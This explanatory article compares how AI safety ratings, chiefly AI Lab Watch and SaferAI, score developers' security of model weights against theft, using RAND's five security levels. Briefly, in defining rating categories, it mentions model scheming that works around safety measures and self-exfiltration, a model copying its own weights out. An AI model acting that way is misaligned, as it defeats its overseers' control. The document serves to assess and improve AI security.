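# How independent AI safety ratings score developers' information security

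## What a security score would have to measure

Several independent groups publish ratings of how safely the leading AI developers work. They assess each company on many smaller items and combine the results into a percentage, a letter grade or a place in a ranking. The ratings cover many subjects, including information security, which means protecting a company's models, code and internal systems against theft, tampering and unauthorised access.

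The earliest of these ratings came out in October 2023, when researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge reviewed the safety policies that AI companies had released at the British government's request. In April 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, launched AI Lab Watch, a website that scored developers on what they were doing to avert extreme risks from AI. SaferAI, a French non-profit, began rating companies' risk management in October 2024. In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, launched its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades companies' safety practices. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored companies on how well their public record matched the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House.

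### Model weights and why someone would steal them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the model's output is good, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored in files that can be terabytes in size, and anyone who copies the files can run the model.

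*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, published in 2024 by RAND, an American policy research organisation, examines the theft of model weights. The reason for focusing on weights is largely economic. Training a frontier model, one that matches or beats the best of its time, takes enormous amounts of computing power and data. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief avoids the cost of training but still needs computers to run the model on, as well as the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND notes that the weights themselves may reveal the architecture.

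Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND, that stolen know-how, such as a training method, is valuable only to an organisation with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. That organisation may then benefit from it over several generations of models. A stolen weight file, by contrast, can be used immediately, without further research.

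For the developer, theft means a competitor gets the product of a huge investment for almost nothing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), arguing for hardware that protects weights, adds that a foreign adversary with stolen weights could erase a national technological lead of what might be years. That estimate is conjecture, and the loss would depend on how fast the adversary was catching up anyway. The danger to everyone else is clearer. Many of a model's safeguards are in its weights, and a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted version. Thieves also escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push a legitimate company towards caution, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

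It is hard to say how often model weights are stolen or leaked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Yet RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both statements can be true if the leaks came from people with legitimate access to the files. The difference hardly matters for security, since the copies can't be recalled in either case. The lack of public cases is also weak evidence that thefts are rare, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

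Distilling a model means training another model on its outputs, which copies some of its abilities without taking the weights. Politicians now call this stealing. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that in July 2026 senior American officials wanted to retaliate against Chinese companies for "distilling" American models. RAND lists distillation among its routes of attack because its scope includes mimicry as well as theft. Securing the weight files doesn't prevent distillation, so the developer has to detect it in its users' queries.

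### RAND's five security levels

Defences that stop a hobbyist will not stop an intelligence service, so RAND defines each level of its scale, from security level 1 (SL1) to security level 5 (SL5), by the most capable attacker that a system should withstand. The last column below gives RAND's rough ceiling for a single operation by that attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of one operation |
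|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far smaller means but real access |
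| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure developed over decades |

RAND chose concrete measures for each level by first listing 38 ways of getting at weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. Experts from AI companies, government and the security industry then helped to estimate how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. RAND placed each countermeasure in the lowest level whose attacker had a realistic chance of using the route it counters, then adjusted the placements after further rounds of consultation. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also have everything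 in SL1 and SL2.

A company's claim to be at SL4 is less definite than a claim to be at SL2. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The definitions of the upper levels are also tentative. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the attacks in question, while for SL5 RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system can do so, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could reach SL5 yet. RAND presents its lists as a way of calibrating measures against outcomes and warns against treating them as a complete standard.

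For a rating, the step from SL2 to SL3 may matter most, because SL2 does not cover threats from insiders. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A foreign intelligence service that wants an employee's help can pose as a group whose aims the employee already shares, such as more openness or slower AI progress, and ask for a favour.

A company's security also depends heavily on its weakest point. If a company guards its data centres well but someone has left a second copy of the weights on a less secure server, a thief will go for that copy. RAND states that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in the defence against another. A rating that adds up points can still give a company with such a gap a high mark.

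Developers do not usually announce where they stand on the scale. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and closed models, the speaker stressed that no public source gives the labs' levels. The speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4.

### Three things that ratings call "security"

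Information security, in the sense that matters for theft, covers somewhat more than model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a breach in which intruders got into Microsoft's email systems. They defeated the company's information security, although nobody has publicly shown that they took a model.

People also use "security" to mean misuse safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful help from a model the company offers. For example, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and filter its inputs and outputs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research non-profit FAR.AI, ranks frontier models by the estimated cost of getting past these safeguards. A company could do very well on that measure and still keep its model weights on a poorly secured server.

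Theft can undo misuse safeguards, because a thief can run the model without the company's filters and train it to stop refusing. But protecting the weights well does not stop a public chatbot from answering dangerous questions. RAND places the misuse of legitimate access outside the scope of its study, yet its SL3 list includes monitoring and blocking malicious queries, presumably because the public interface could also be used to copy the model. A rater could easily credit the same filter under both security and misuse prevention.

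Another kind of security covers products and user data, including the accounts, conversations and uploaded files of people who use an AI service. A business choosing a chatbot for its staff will mostly ask about this kind. A breach can expose user data or model weights without exposing the other, and leaked conversations alone can seriously harm customers. Evidence that a company protects its customers' files is at best indirect evidence that it protects its models, since the two may sit on different systems managed by different people.

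Some raters keep weight protection and misuse safeguards apart under names of their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which follows SaferAI's method, has separate scores for "containment", the control of who can access a model and its weights, and for "deployment", the measures against misuse. (In the news, "containment" more often means keeping an AI system inside its test environment, which is another matter again.)

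### Four grades of evidence

Once a rater has chosen which kind of security to score and against which attacker, it still needs a way to tell whether a protection is in place. The evidence can be a promise to introduce a control, a claim that the control exists, proof that it exists, or a test showing that it works.

One control from RAND's SL3 list can serve as an example for all four. It allows at most 20 people to copy the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, and the company must record it. Up to 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 may run their own code on them through a channel that restricts how much data comes out. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

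A promise about this control would typically appear in a company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which protections. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one framework that commits the developer to strong access controls on code and parameters, but only "if and when we observe evidence" that its models have become proficient in certain dangerous areas. This commitment is useful because critics can hold the company to it. But readers can't learn from it how many people can copy the weights today, and because it contains no number, nobody will be able to tell later whether the company kept to it.

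A claim describes a company's current security, for example that only 20 employees can copy the weights. Such a claim can be false, so the company takes a risk by making it, especially in a disclosure that the law requires. Outsiders still have only the company's word, and the company may be mistaken, for instance because employees changed teams and kept their old permissions. RAND's SL2 even allows researchers to have untracked copies on other servers, provided that the same protections cover them.

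Proving that a developer limits who can copy its weights requires an independent check. An outside auditor might inspect the list of accounts with permission to copy, the settings that enforce the list, and the log of copies made. RAND's SL1 already includes a log of which account accessed the weights and when, and SL2 adds records that nobody can edit and a review by an accredited outside firm. If the auditor finds 20 names, that confirms the limit in the system examined, but the weights may still be exposed in other ways. An old backup would not show up on the list, and RAND warns that popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings gives its users full access to the weights.

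To find such gaps, testers have to try to get round the limit. They might act as an employee who isn't one of the 20 authorised people and try to get the weights out. RAND's SL3 calls for an elite outside team that tests insider threats among other things, and SL4 adds repeated attempts to steal the weights, both by hand and with automated tools. A failed attempt is good evidence that the limit would hold against attackers about as strong as the testers. But if five people fail after trying for a month, that is weak evidence that a state with 100 specialists and a year would fail too, which is why RAND wants people with experience of intelligence agencies involved in the SL4 tests. The limit reduces the number of people worth bribing, but the tests would not show whether one of the 20 authorised people could be bribed.

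Developers keep much of the better evidence private, sometimes for good reason. RAND accepts that they cannot responsibly share some information about their security, and a detailed account of who can copy the weights would help a spy decide whom to recruit. A rater who works from public documents will therefore find mostly promises and claims, and has to decide how much credit to give each.

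## AI Lab Watch: scoring preparation against the strongest attackers

Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch largely by himself, using public information. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described the site at its launch on 30 April as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He collected actions that AI companies could take, then checked which companies were taking them. In May 2025 he announced in *I made a new safety scorecard* that he had replaced the scorecard and redone its content from scratch, so readers can learn little about a company by comparing its old and new scores. In the new version, he scored security only on whether a company is preparing to hold off the most capable states in the world, which is a very demanding test.

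### Two layers of weights

The 2025 scorecard covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Each criterion describes something a company could do, and Stein-Perlman judged how far each company had done it. He sorted the criteria into seven categories. Some criteria count for more than others within their category, and the categories have different weights in the overall score:

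overall score = the sum, over all seven categories, of category weight × category score

Security makes up 12% of a company's overall score on the homepage of AI Lab Watch (2025), so Google DeepMind's security score of 5%, the highest of the seven companies, added 0.6 of a percentage point to its total. Risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, has the largest weight at 27%. Preventing harm from scheming, in which a model pretends to behave well while it works around safety measures, counts for 21%. The other categories are support for safety research (14%), misuse prevention (12%), sharing information about risks (8%) and planning (6%).

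Stein-Perlman based both layers of weights on how important an item currently is for safety and how much signal the evidence on it gives, so the 12% isn't only his estimate of how much security matters. A category can lose weight because outsiders can't see enough, and this may have happened to security. In his August 2025 post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he called security more important and much harder than misuse prevention, yet the two have equal weight on his scorecard. He also complained there that OpenAI disclosed nothing substantive about its security and Google DeepMind almost nothing.

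He told readers, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and called the scores and weights largely judgement calls. In the discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers if its author didn't feel great about them. The reply was that the numbers convey a lot of real information and that nobody had a better substitute. One of the site's designers added that they show people where to look, usually where companies differ most or where scores are unusually high or low.

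Another reader thought it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. For security, 100% would presumably mean that a company had made every preparation Stein-Perlman wanted. Lower scores are harder to interpret. A score of 5% does not mean a 5% chance of withstanding an attack, and there is no way to convert it into one of RAND's security levels.

### Why present security was hard to score

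The 2024 version had a general security category, which readers doubted from the start. In the comments on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, one reader wrote that Google had better information security than OpenAI and Anthropic because it had much more experience of protecting assets. Stein-Perlman had the same impression, but he explained that objective criteria based on public information measure the quality of a company's security poorly, and he asked for suggestions that would give Google appropriate credit. The most concrete answer was that Google uses YubiKeys, small hardware keys that staff need in order to log in, while other places didn't reliably do even that, but nobody in the exchange knew what a good checklist would look like.

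A company has little reason to publish its login rules, so a start-up that writes at length about its security could score higher than an older company that has better defences but says less about them. Plans are easier to score because a company can publish a roadmap without giving attackers much help. Stein-Perlman avoided part of the problem by scoring preparation, whether or not that was his reason for changing the category. But a plan is also easy to write. To show that it could put strong security in place, a company might have to set up a working server to that standard and let well-funded professionals try to break in, which is a lot of work for a slightly higher score.

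### The reasons for choosing the strongest attacker

Stein-Perlman named the 2025 category "Prep for extreme security". Under it, companies should prepare to protect their weights and code "even from top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions", and be ready by the time AI massively speeds up research and development. RAND defines SL5 as security against the same attackers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that such institutions have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

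He had explained his reasoning in October 2024, in *What AI companies should do*. Once AI systems can greatly accelerate AI research, anyone who steals the weights of such a system can use it to build better ones. The theft would quickly create a rival at the frontier. The original developer could then no longer slow down for safety without losing its lead, and any agreement that depended on keeping the technology in few hands would become impossible. He thought such systems could plausibly appear as early as 2027.

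He wanted companies to have "extreme security optionality", the ability to switch to extreme security quickly. The switch should take about three months, cost no more than roughly $10 billion at the start and another $10 billion a year, and slow research by no more than about 75%. He did not want companies to operate under extreme security straight away, because it is costly and he thought it wasn't yet necessary. In August 2025 he added that even a safety-focused company shouldn't move to SL5 on its own, partly because less careful companies would then rush it.

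Stein-Perlman argued for starting years ahead mostly because of the physical work involved. He expected AI to boost security work substantially by the time extreme security became necessary, but not to speed up physical work in the same way. He therefore advised companies to begin by building data centres that could be made extremely secure, or by converting existing ones. He accepted that a simpler promise, not to create a very dangerous model until the company could protect the weights, would be enough if kept. But he worried that a company that had put off the building work would reach that point unprepared, and would then either go ahead unsafely or pause while less scrupulous companies raced on.

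According to the post, a company should also develop a roadmap, publicly explain and justify its main security goals, and perhaps publish some evidence, such as a redacted summary by the testers who tried to break in. He listed practical measures, including upload limits that keep large files from leaving the network and controls that require several people to approve access. He also suggested asking the American government for help with test attacks, physical security and vetting employees. He left research secrets out of the target because guarding them as closely would make it much harder for staff to talk to people outside the company, which he thought could hurt their ability to think clearly.

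He considered RAND's SL5 a weaker goal than his own, presumably because RAND requires only a plausible claim that an SL5 system would withstand attack. He still thought SL5 was reasonable for the time being, and by August 2025 he was using it as the standard that companies needed to reach.

### The last scores

In the final version, Google DeepMind scores 5% for security, Anthropic scores 3%, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek all score 0%. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, saying he might return to it or hand it to someone else, so the scores don't reflect later changes. Anthropic has since published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals include preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. A public roadmap was one of the things he had asked for.

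The only two companies with any points also had the most definite plans against stronger attackers. In his August 2025 post, Stein-Perlman noted that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models against states. In its safety framework, Anthropic promised a standard that would stop state-level adversaries from stealing weights, to be in place by the time AI could dramatically accelerate progress. Google DeepMind planned to go no higher than SL4, and only for models that could fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost. OpenAI intended to write a higher standard later, and xAI had said nothing about future security. Stein-Perlman doubted the companies' plans and thought that Anthropic, like the others, was not on track to stop states in time.

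These plans would explain why Google DeepMind and Anthropic got a few points and OpenAI and xAI got none, but not why Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic with a less ambitious plan. Google's long experience with security might be the reason, but the gap is only two percentage points and the scores depend on judgement calls, so it needs little explanation.

The zeros also mean different things for different companies. Meta and DeepSeek had published the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal those. Their low scores matter mainly for models they haven't released and any more powerful ones they might keep private.

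The security scores also did not change when the companies began to make new claims about security. In July and August 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI followed Anthropic in acknowledging that their most powerful models might help extremists to make biological weapons, and in presenting their security as part of the protection against this. All seven security scores on the final homepage are the same as on 13 July 2025, although in that time Stein-Perlman raised OpenAI's score for misuse prevention from 5% to 9%, Anthropic's from 12% to 14% and xAI's from 0% to 1%. Leaving the security scores unchanged was consistent with his method, because keeping out extremists is far easier than keeping out a leading intelligence service. However, people who followed only the scores would not have noticed that the companies had made claims about security.

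### How the choice of attacker changes the result

Stein-Perlman examined those claims in his August 2025 post. The companies differ much more there than on the scorecard, whose results are in the last column below.

| Developer | Its claim about current security | Stein-Perlman's view | Score for preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups and corporate spies, but not against some insiders | Adequate for current models if true, but the exception for insiders is dubious | 3% |
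| Google DeepMind | Has implemented SL2 | Credible, but seems inadequate for current models | 5% |
| OpenAI | Has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, with no attacker specified | Probably slightly above SL2 | 0% |
| xAI | Could stop a motivated attacker without state backing | Very implausible | 0% |

If Stein-Perlman had set the bar at SL2, Google DeepMind would have passed, because he believed its security claim, and OpenAI probably would have too. At SL3, only Anthropic would have had a serious case, and a disputed one. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, while Anthropic's standard excludes employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Stein-Perlman suspected that this exclusion covers many people, and an outside hacker who takes over any of their accounts gets the same access. At SL5, all seven companies fail. With the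 same defences, the number of companies that do acceptably therefore ranges from two or three to none, depending on the bar.

A score based on the strongest attackers can hide differences in security against weaker ones. OpenAI and xAI both have 0%, although Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI was a little above SL2 and saw little reason to expect xAI to have better security than its competitors. A business partner or a regulator worried about criminals would want to know about any difference between the two companies. A company that spent a year and a great deal of money moving from SL2 to SL3 might see no change in its score, even though it had made theft harder for most of the people likely to attempt it.

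Stein-Perlman believed SL3 was the appropriate level for the models of mid-2025, since criminals might steal the weights and publish them. He set the scorecard's target higher because he thought almost all the risk came from more powerful future models. If he is right, a high mark for stopping criminals could do harm by making a company look nearly safe when it had barely begun the difficult part. The near-zero scores prevent that misunderstanding. They also fit his view that protecting weights against states was still largely an open problem, although companies could be doing much better.

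A scorecard could avoid the trade-off by scoring present protection against criminals and preparation against states separately. Scoring present protection would bring back the difficulty from 2024. Stein-Perlman's assessments of present security rest on what the companies claimed, how plausible he found their claims and, for OpenAI, what he called a guess.

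## SaferAI: scoring written commitments on security

SaferAI scores developers on what they have committed to in writing. Its first ratings, in October 2024, used a five-point scale and considered everything a company had made public, including research papers and the model cards that companies release with new models. In July 2025 it switched to percentage scores based on 65 criteria and began considering only the companies' safety frameworks. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), even companies that stress safety, such as Anthropic, fell far short of strong risk management.

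*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains SaferAI's full method and applies it to twelve companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework. Four more joined later, but DeepSeek never signed. Only twelve companies have published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A company without a framework gets no score, which is more lenient than giving it a zero. SaferAI didn't rate Mistral, which had signed the agreement but not published a framework, even though Mistral is one of the two companies in RAND's count of leaked models.

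### The scale and the four dimensions

On each criterion, SaferAI gives a framework one of seven marks. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the practice, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 25% for a partial and sketchy treatment, and 50% for a decent one with important gaps. It gets 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for an exemplary treatment that leaves nothing out. The marks are closer together at both ends because SaferAI thinks telling a brief mention from no mention takes more precision than telling two middling treatments apart. Soft wording lowers the mark, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

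SaferAI's descriptions of the marks refer to implementation as well as wording. At 75%, for example, implementation "appears thorough", and Semafor reported that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion. But the raters read only the frameworks, so they could judge how thoroughly a company described a practice, not whether the company followed it.

SaferAI groups its criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers how a company works out which dangers its models pose. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it accepts and which warning signs trigger which protections. Risk treatment covers the protections themselves, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them. SaferAI adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, which have managed serious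 risks for decades. It calls them an aspirational benchmark and expected low scores. The totals range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. SaferAI accepts that reasonable people could disagree about some scores, such as whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Readers who disagree can look up the passage and the reasoning, which they can't do with most ratings.

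### What a framework has to contain on security

SaferAI's containment criteria cover theft and also "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

In SaferAI's method, a company should first choose key risk indicators (KRIs), which are signs that a model is becoming dangerous, such as a test result showing that it can help build a biological weapon. The company should set a threshold for each KRI and state how strong its protections must be once a model crosses that threshold. This required strength is a key control indicator (KCI) threshold. Finally, the company should describe the measures it will use to meet each KCI threshold.

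Suppose a developer commits to securing a model against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees once the model can greatly speed up AI research. That capability is the KRI threshold, and security against those attackers is the containment KCI. RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights would be one measure for achieving that security.

Five criteria deal only with containment. The table gives SaferAI's wording for each criterion, its weight within its group, and the most it can add to a company's total.

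| Criterion | Weight in its group | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|
| "All KRI thresholds have corresponding qualitative containment KCI thresholds" | 50% of containment KCIs | 0.85 points |
| "All KRI thresholds have corresponding quantitative containment KCI thresholds" | 50% of containment KCIs | 0.85 points |
| "Containment measures are precisely defined for all KCI thresholds" | 60% of containment measures | 2.63 points |
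| "Proof that containment measures are sufficient to meet the thresholds" | 40% of containment measures | 1.75 points |
| "Strong third party verification process to verify that the containment measures meet the threshold" | Replaces definition and proof if it beats their weighted average | 4.38 points, in place of those two |

For the KCI criteria, a company has to state a level that all its measures together must reach, and SaferAI mentions security levels as an example. For misuse safeguards, SaferAI suggests that a company could require that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed, which testers can measure by making thousands of attempts. It is hard to say what a similar number for theft would look like, because nobody can stage thousands of realistic thefts by a foreign intelligence service. Google DeepMind earned half marks for a quantitative level by referring to RAND's security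 levels, presumably because RAND attaches rough numbers of people, months and dollars to each kind of attacker.

When scoring how companies define their measures, SaferAI accepts measures that are "planned or already implemented". A company that already lets only 20 people copy the weights therefore scores no higher than one that plans to introduce the same limit later, if both describe it equally well. A business customer or regulator would care a great deal about whether the limit is already in place.

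Before a model crosses the KRI threshold, the company must show that its measures would reach the required level, or at least give evidence that they probably would, with a stated degree of confidence. A company that only has a process for gathering such evidence can score up to 50%. The raters look only at the written framework, so a good score does not mean that anyone has inspected the company's systems.

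Third-party verification can be a security audit, again before the threshold. The company should explain how it chooses the experts, what expertise they need and how it ensures their independence. SaferAI treats outside verification as an alternative to a company's own account, so a developer that publishes few details can still earn full marks by letting outsiders check. That is sensible for security, where some details should stay secret. But a company gains nothing from adding an audit unless the audit scores higher than the average of its definition and proof scores. No framework scored above 25% for outside verification, and every framework that scored anything there had a higher average for definition and proof, so the audits that companies had promised did not raise any containment score.

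### How many points security is worth

Each criterion is part of a group, which is part of a larger group, so its share of the total comes from multiplying the weights together. Risk analysis and evaluation is 25% of the total. Within it, 65% goes to turning a company's risk tolerance into thresholds, 30% of that to KCIs, and 35% of that to containment KCIs:

25% × 65% × 30% × 35% = 1.71%

Risk treatment is also 25% of the total. Half of it goes to protective measures, and 35% of that half to containment:

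25% × 50% × 35% = 4.38%

Altogether, containment is worth 6.1 points out of 100. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scores 10% overall and almost nothing for containment. Perfect containment scores alone would raise its total to 16%. A company whose framework left out the protection of its weights but was otherwise flawless could still score about 94%, if the omission didn't lower its other scores.

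SaferAI gives security 6.1 points and misuse safeguards the same. Stein-Perlman's scorecard also weights the two equally, but gives security 12%, about twice as much as SaferAI does. SaferAI chose its weights by judging how important each item is for managing risk well. Some of the resulting weights are odd. A company can earn 2.5 points for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions, nearly as much as for precisely defining its containment measures at every level of danger. A management risk committee that meets regularly is worth 1.6 points, about the same as all the key control indicators (KCIs) for containment.

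Security also partly affects scores on criteria that cover several kinds of protection. One, worth 3.25 points, is whether a company has a policy of halting development if it can't reach a required KCI. Such a policy resembles the simpler promise that Stein-Perlman said he would accept if companies kept it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest on this criterion, with 50% each. xAI hedged its policy heavily, writing only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in certain conditions.

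Another 3.25 points depend on whether a company justifies its choice of protections by showing that they keep the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind leads here too, with 50%, or about 1.6 points, which is more than it earned for its containment KCIs. The score is largely for explaining a security risk, namely why a stolen model could help a thief develop still more powerful ones.

A single promise about security can count toward more than one score. OpenAI promised independent security audits for its more dangerous models. This promise didn't affect its containment score, but it helped OpenAI get 50% for outside review of how it monitors its protections and another 50% for involving external auditors, which together add 2 points. Anthropic got 50% for outside validation of its risk models (its accounts of how harm could come about), mainly because it expected its security auditors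 to examine such work, though it hadn't promised the same for its main risk areas. It also earned credit for its risk culture by making security training mandatory. A company can therefore gain slightly more than the 6.1 points by writing about security.

### How the twelve frameworks scored

The table lists the companies by the points they earned for containment. The last column shows SaferAI's scores multiplied by their weights. "In words" and "in numbers" refer to the qualitative and quantitative KCIs.

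| Developer | Required level, in words | Required level, in numbers | Measures defined | Proof | Outside verification | Points out of 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 90% | 50% | 0% | 3.7 |
| Microsoft | 50% | 0% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Anthropic | 50% | 10% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2.3 |
| G42 | 90% | 0% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 2.2 |
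| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.8 |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.5 |
| Meta | 75% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1.1 |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.7 |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1 |

Amazon scores 74% for containment measures as a whole, the highest in that group. SaferAI credits it with "detailed security infrastructure descriptions filling nearly three pages", which name the encryption standards Amazon uses. Amazon also checks some of its measures with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless to a thief without the key, but an employee with permission to decrypt the weights can still copy them. Naming a good encryption standard is therefore little evidence of protection against the insiders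 that RAND worries about at SL3.

Anthropic is in the middle with 40%. It described its security measures for ASL-2, the second of its AI Safety Levels, in six areas ranging from its supply chain to its offices. For the next level, which covers more dangerous models, SaferAI found "only high-level outcome descriptions".

xAI got 0%. It had written that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and SaferAI objected that this "provides no detail on what these measures entail". The sentence is a claim about present security, which sounds stronger than a promise, but a reader can't check it or even tell what would make it false.

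Some companies stated how secure they needed to be without explaining how they would get there. Meta scored 75% for describing its required security levels in words but only 10% for defining the measures to reach them. At its critical level, only "a small number of experts" would have access. RAND sets a similar limit on who can copy the weights, but gives a number. OpenAI, by contrast, described its security measures for models of High capability in some detail, though not for those of Critical capability, its top level, and declined to state how much protection would be enough. A critic could check whether OpenAI had introduced the measures but would have no standard for judging whether they were sufficient.

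G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, scored highest for the security levels it requires, which it describes in words. Its framework says certain models should be secure enough that malicious people or organisations, including state-sponsored ones, would be highly unlikely to get the weights. Taken literally, this includes attackers that RAND thought in 2024 nobody could reliably keep out. SaferAI gave G42 90% for setting the target and 10% for showing that its measures would reach it. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so it gave the highest mark for required levels to a document it had worked on. That doesn't make the score wrong, and the relevant passage is public.

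Even a leading commitment, such as Google DeepMind's, can be soft. Its framework links dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels and gives reasons, as SaferAI wants. But in one of the passages SaferAI quotes, the company writes that much stronger security "is therefore recommended", which is not a promise to implement it.

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have group scores of 63%, 30% and 5% on containment KCIs. They rank in the same order on Stein-Perlman's security scores, at 5%, 3% and 0%, probably because companies get credit in both ratings for saying which attackers they mean to stop. SaferAI's scores are much higher because a company can earn them by setting out a target clearly, whether or not it is preparing to reach it.

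### The best that companies offered, and what was missing

To find out what would be possible today, SaferAI took the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and combined them with its usual weights. A company that adopted every one of these practices would score 54% overall, three times the median. (In its discussion and conclusion, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives 51%, which results from using the best single company's score for risk analysis instead of the best score on each criterion.)

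For containment alone, a company that took its required levels in words from G42, its levels in numbers from Google DeepMind, and its measures and proof from Amazon would score 4.4 of the 6.1 points, or 73%. The median company scores about 28%. Frameworks are therefore better on security than on most other subjects, though still poor. SaferAI says this is because companies can borrow from established practice in computer security, while there is less to borrow for other AI risks. For misuse safeguards, the best score for measures is only 40%.

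Amazon had the best containment measures and G42 the best description of a required level, though SaferAI counts neither among the five companies at the frontier. Companies outside that group have the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI suggests either that leading developers might learn from the others, or that companies with less capable models may find it easier to write ambitious commitments because they are less likely to have to carry them out soon. A simpler possible explanation for Amazon's result is that it already had security documents from its huge cloud business.

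No company gave proof that its security measures would reach the level it had set. Amazon scored highest, at 50%, which is the most a company can get without such proof. No company described a strong process for outside verification either. Anthropic mentioned planned independent audits but had not made them mandatory, and OpenAI gave no detail on audits for models of Critical capability. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. That promise would also cover security assessments, so readers can't assume they will hear about bad results even when a company invites auditors in.

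### Changes in the criteria and the frameworks

An earlier set of scores for five companies shows how sensitive the scores are to the wording of the criteria. The table in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025) has the same weights as the later version, but its criteria for containment KCIs require levels for "most" KRI thresholds rather than "all".

Anthropic's score for containment KCIs fell from 43% in July to 30% later, and its score on the qualitative criterion fell from 75% to 50%. SaferAI points out that Anthropic had set no containment level for ASL-4, its next level up, and this gap counts for more when the criterion includes the word "all". So Anthropic probably lost points because SaferAI changed the criterion, and its security commitments may not have weakened. The drop lowered its total by only about a fifth of a point. SaferAI says it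 keeps its methodology fixed so that readers can follow companies over time, but it evidently changed the methodology here.

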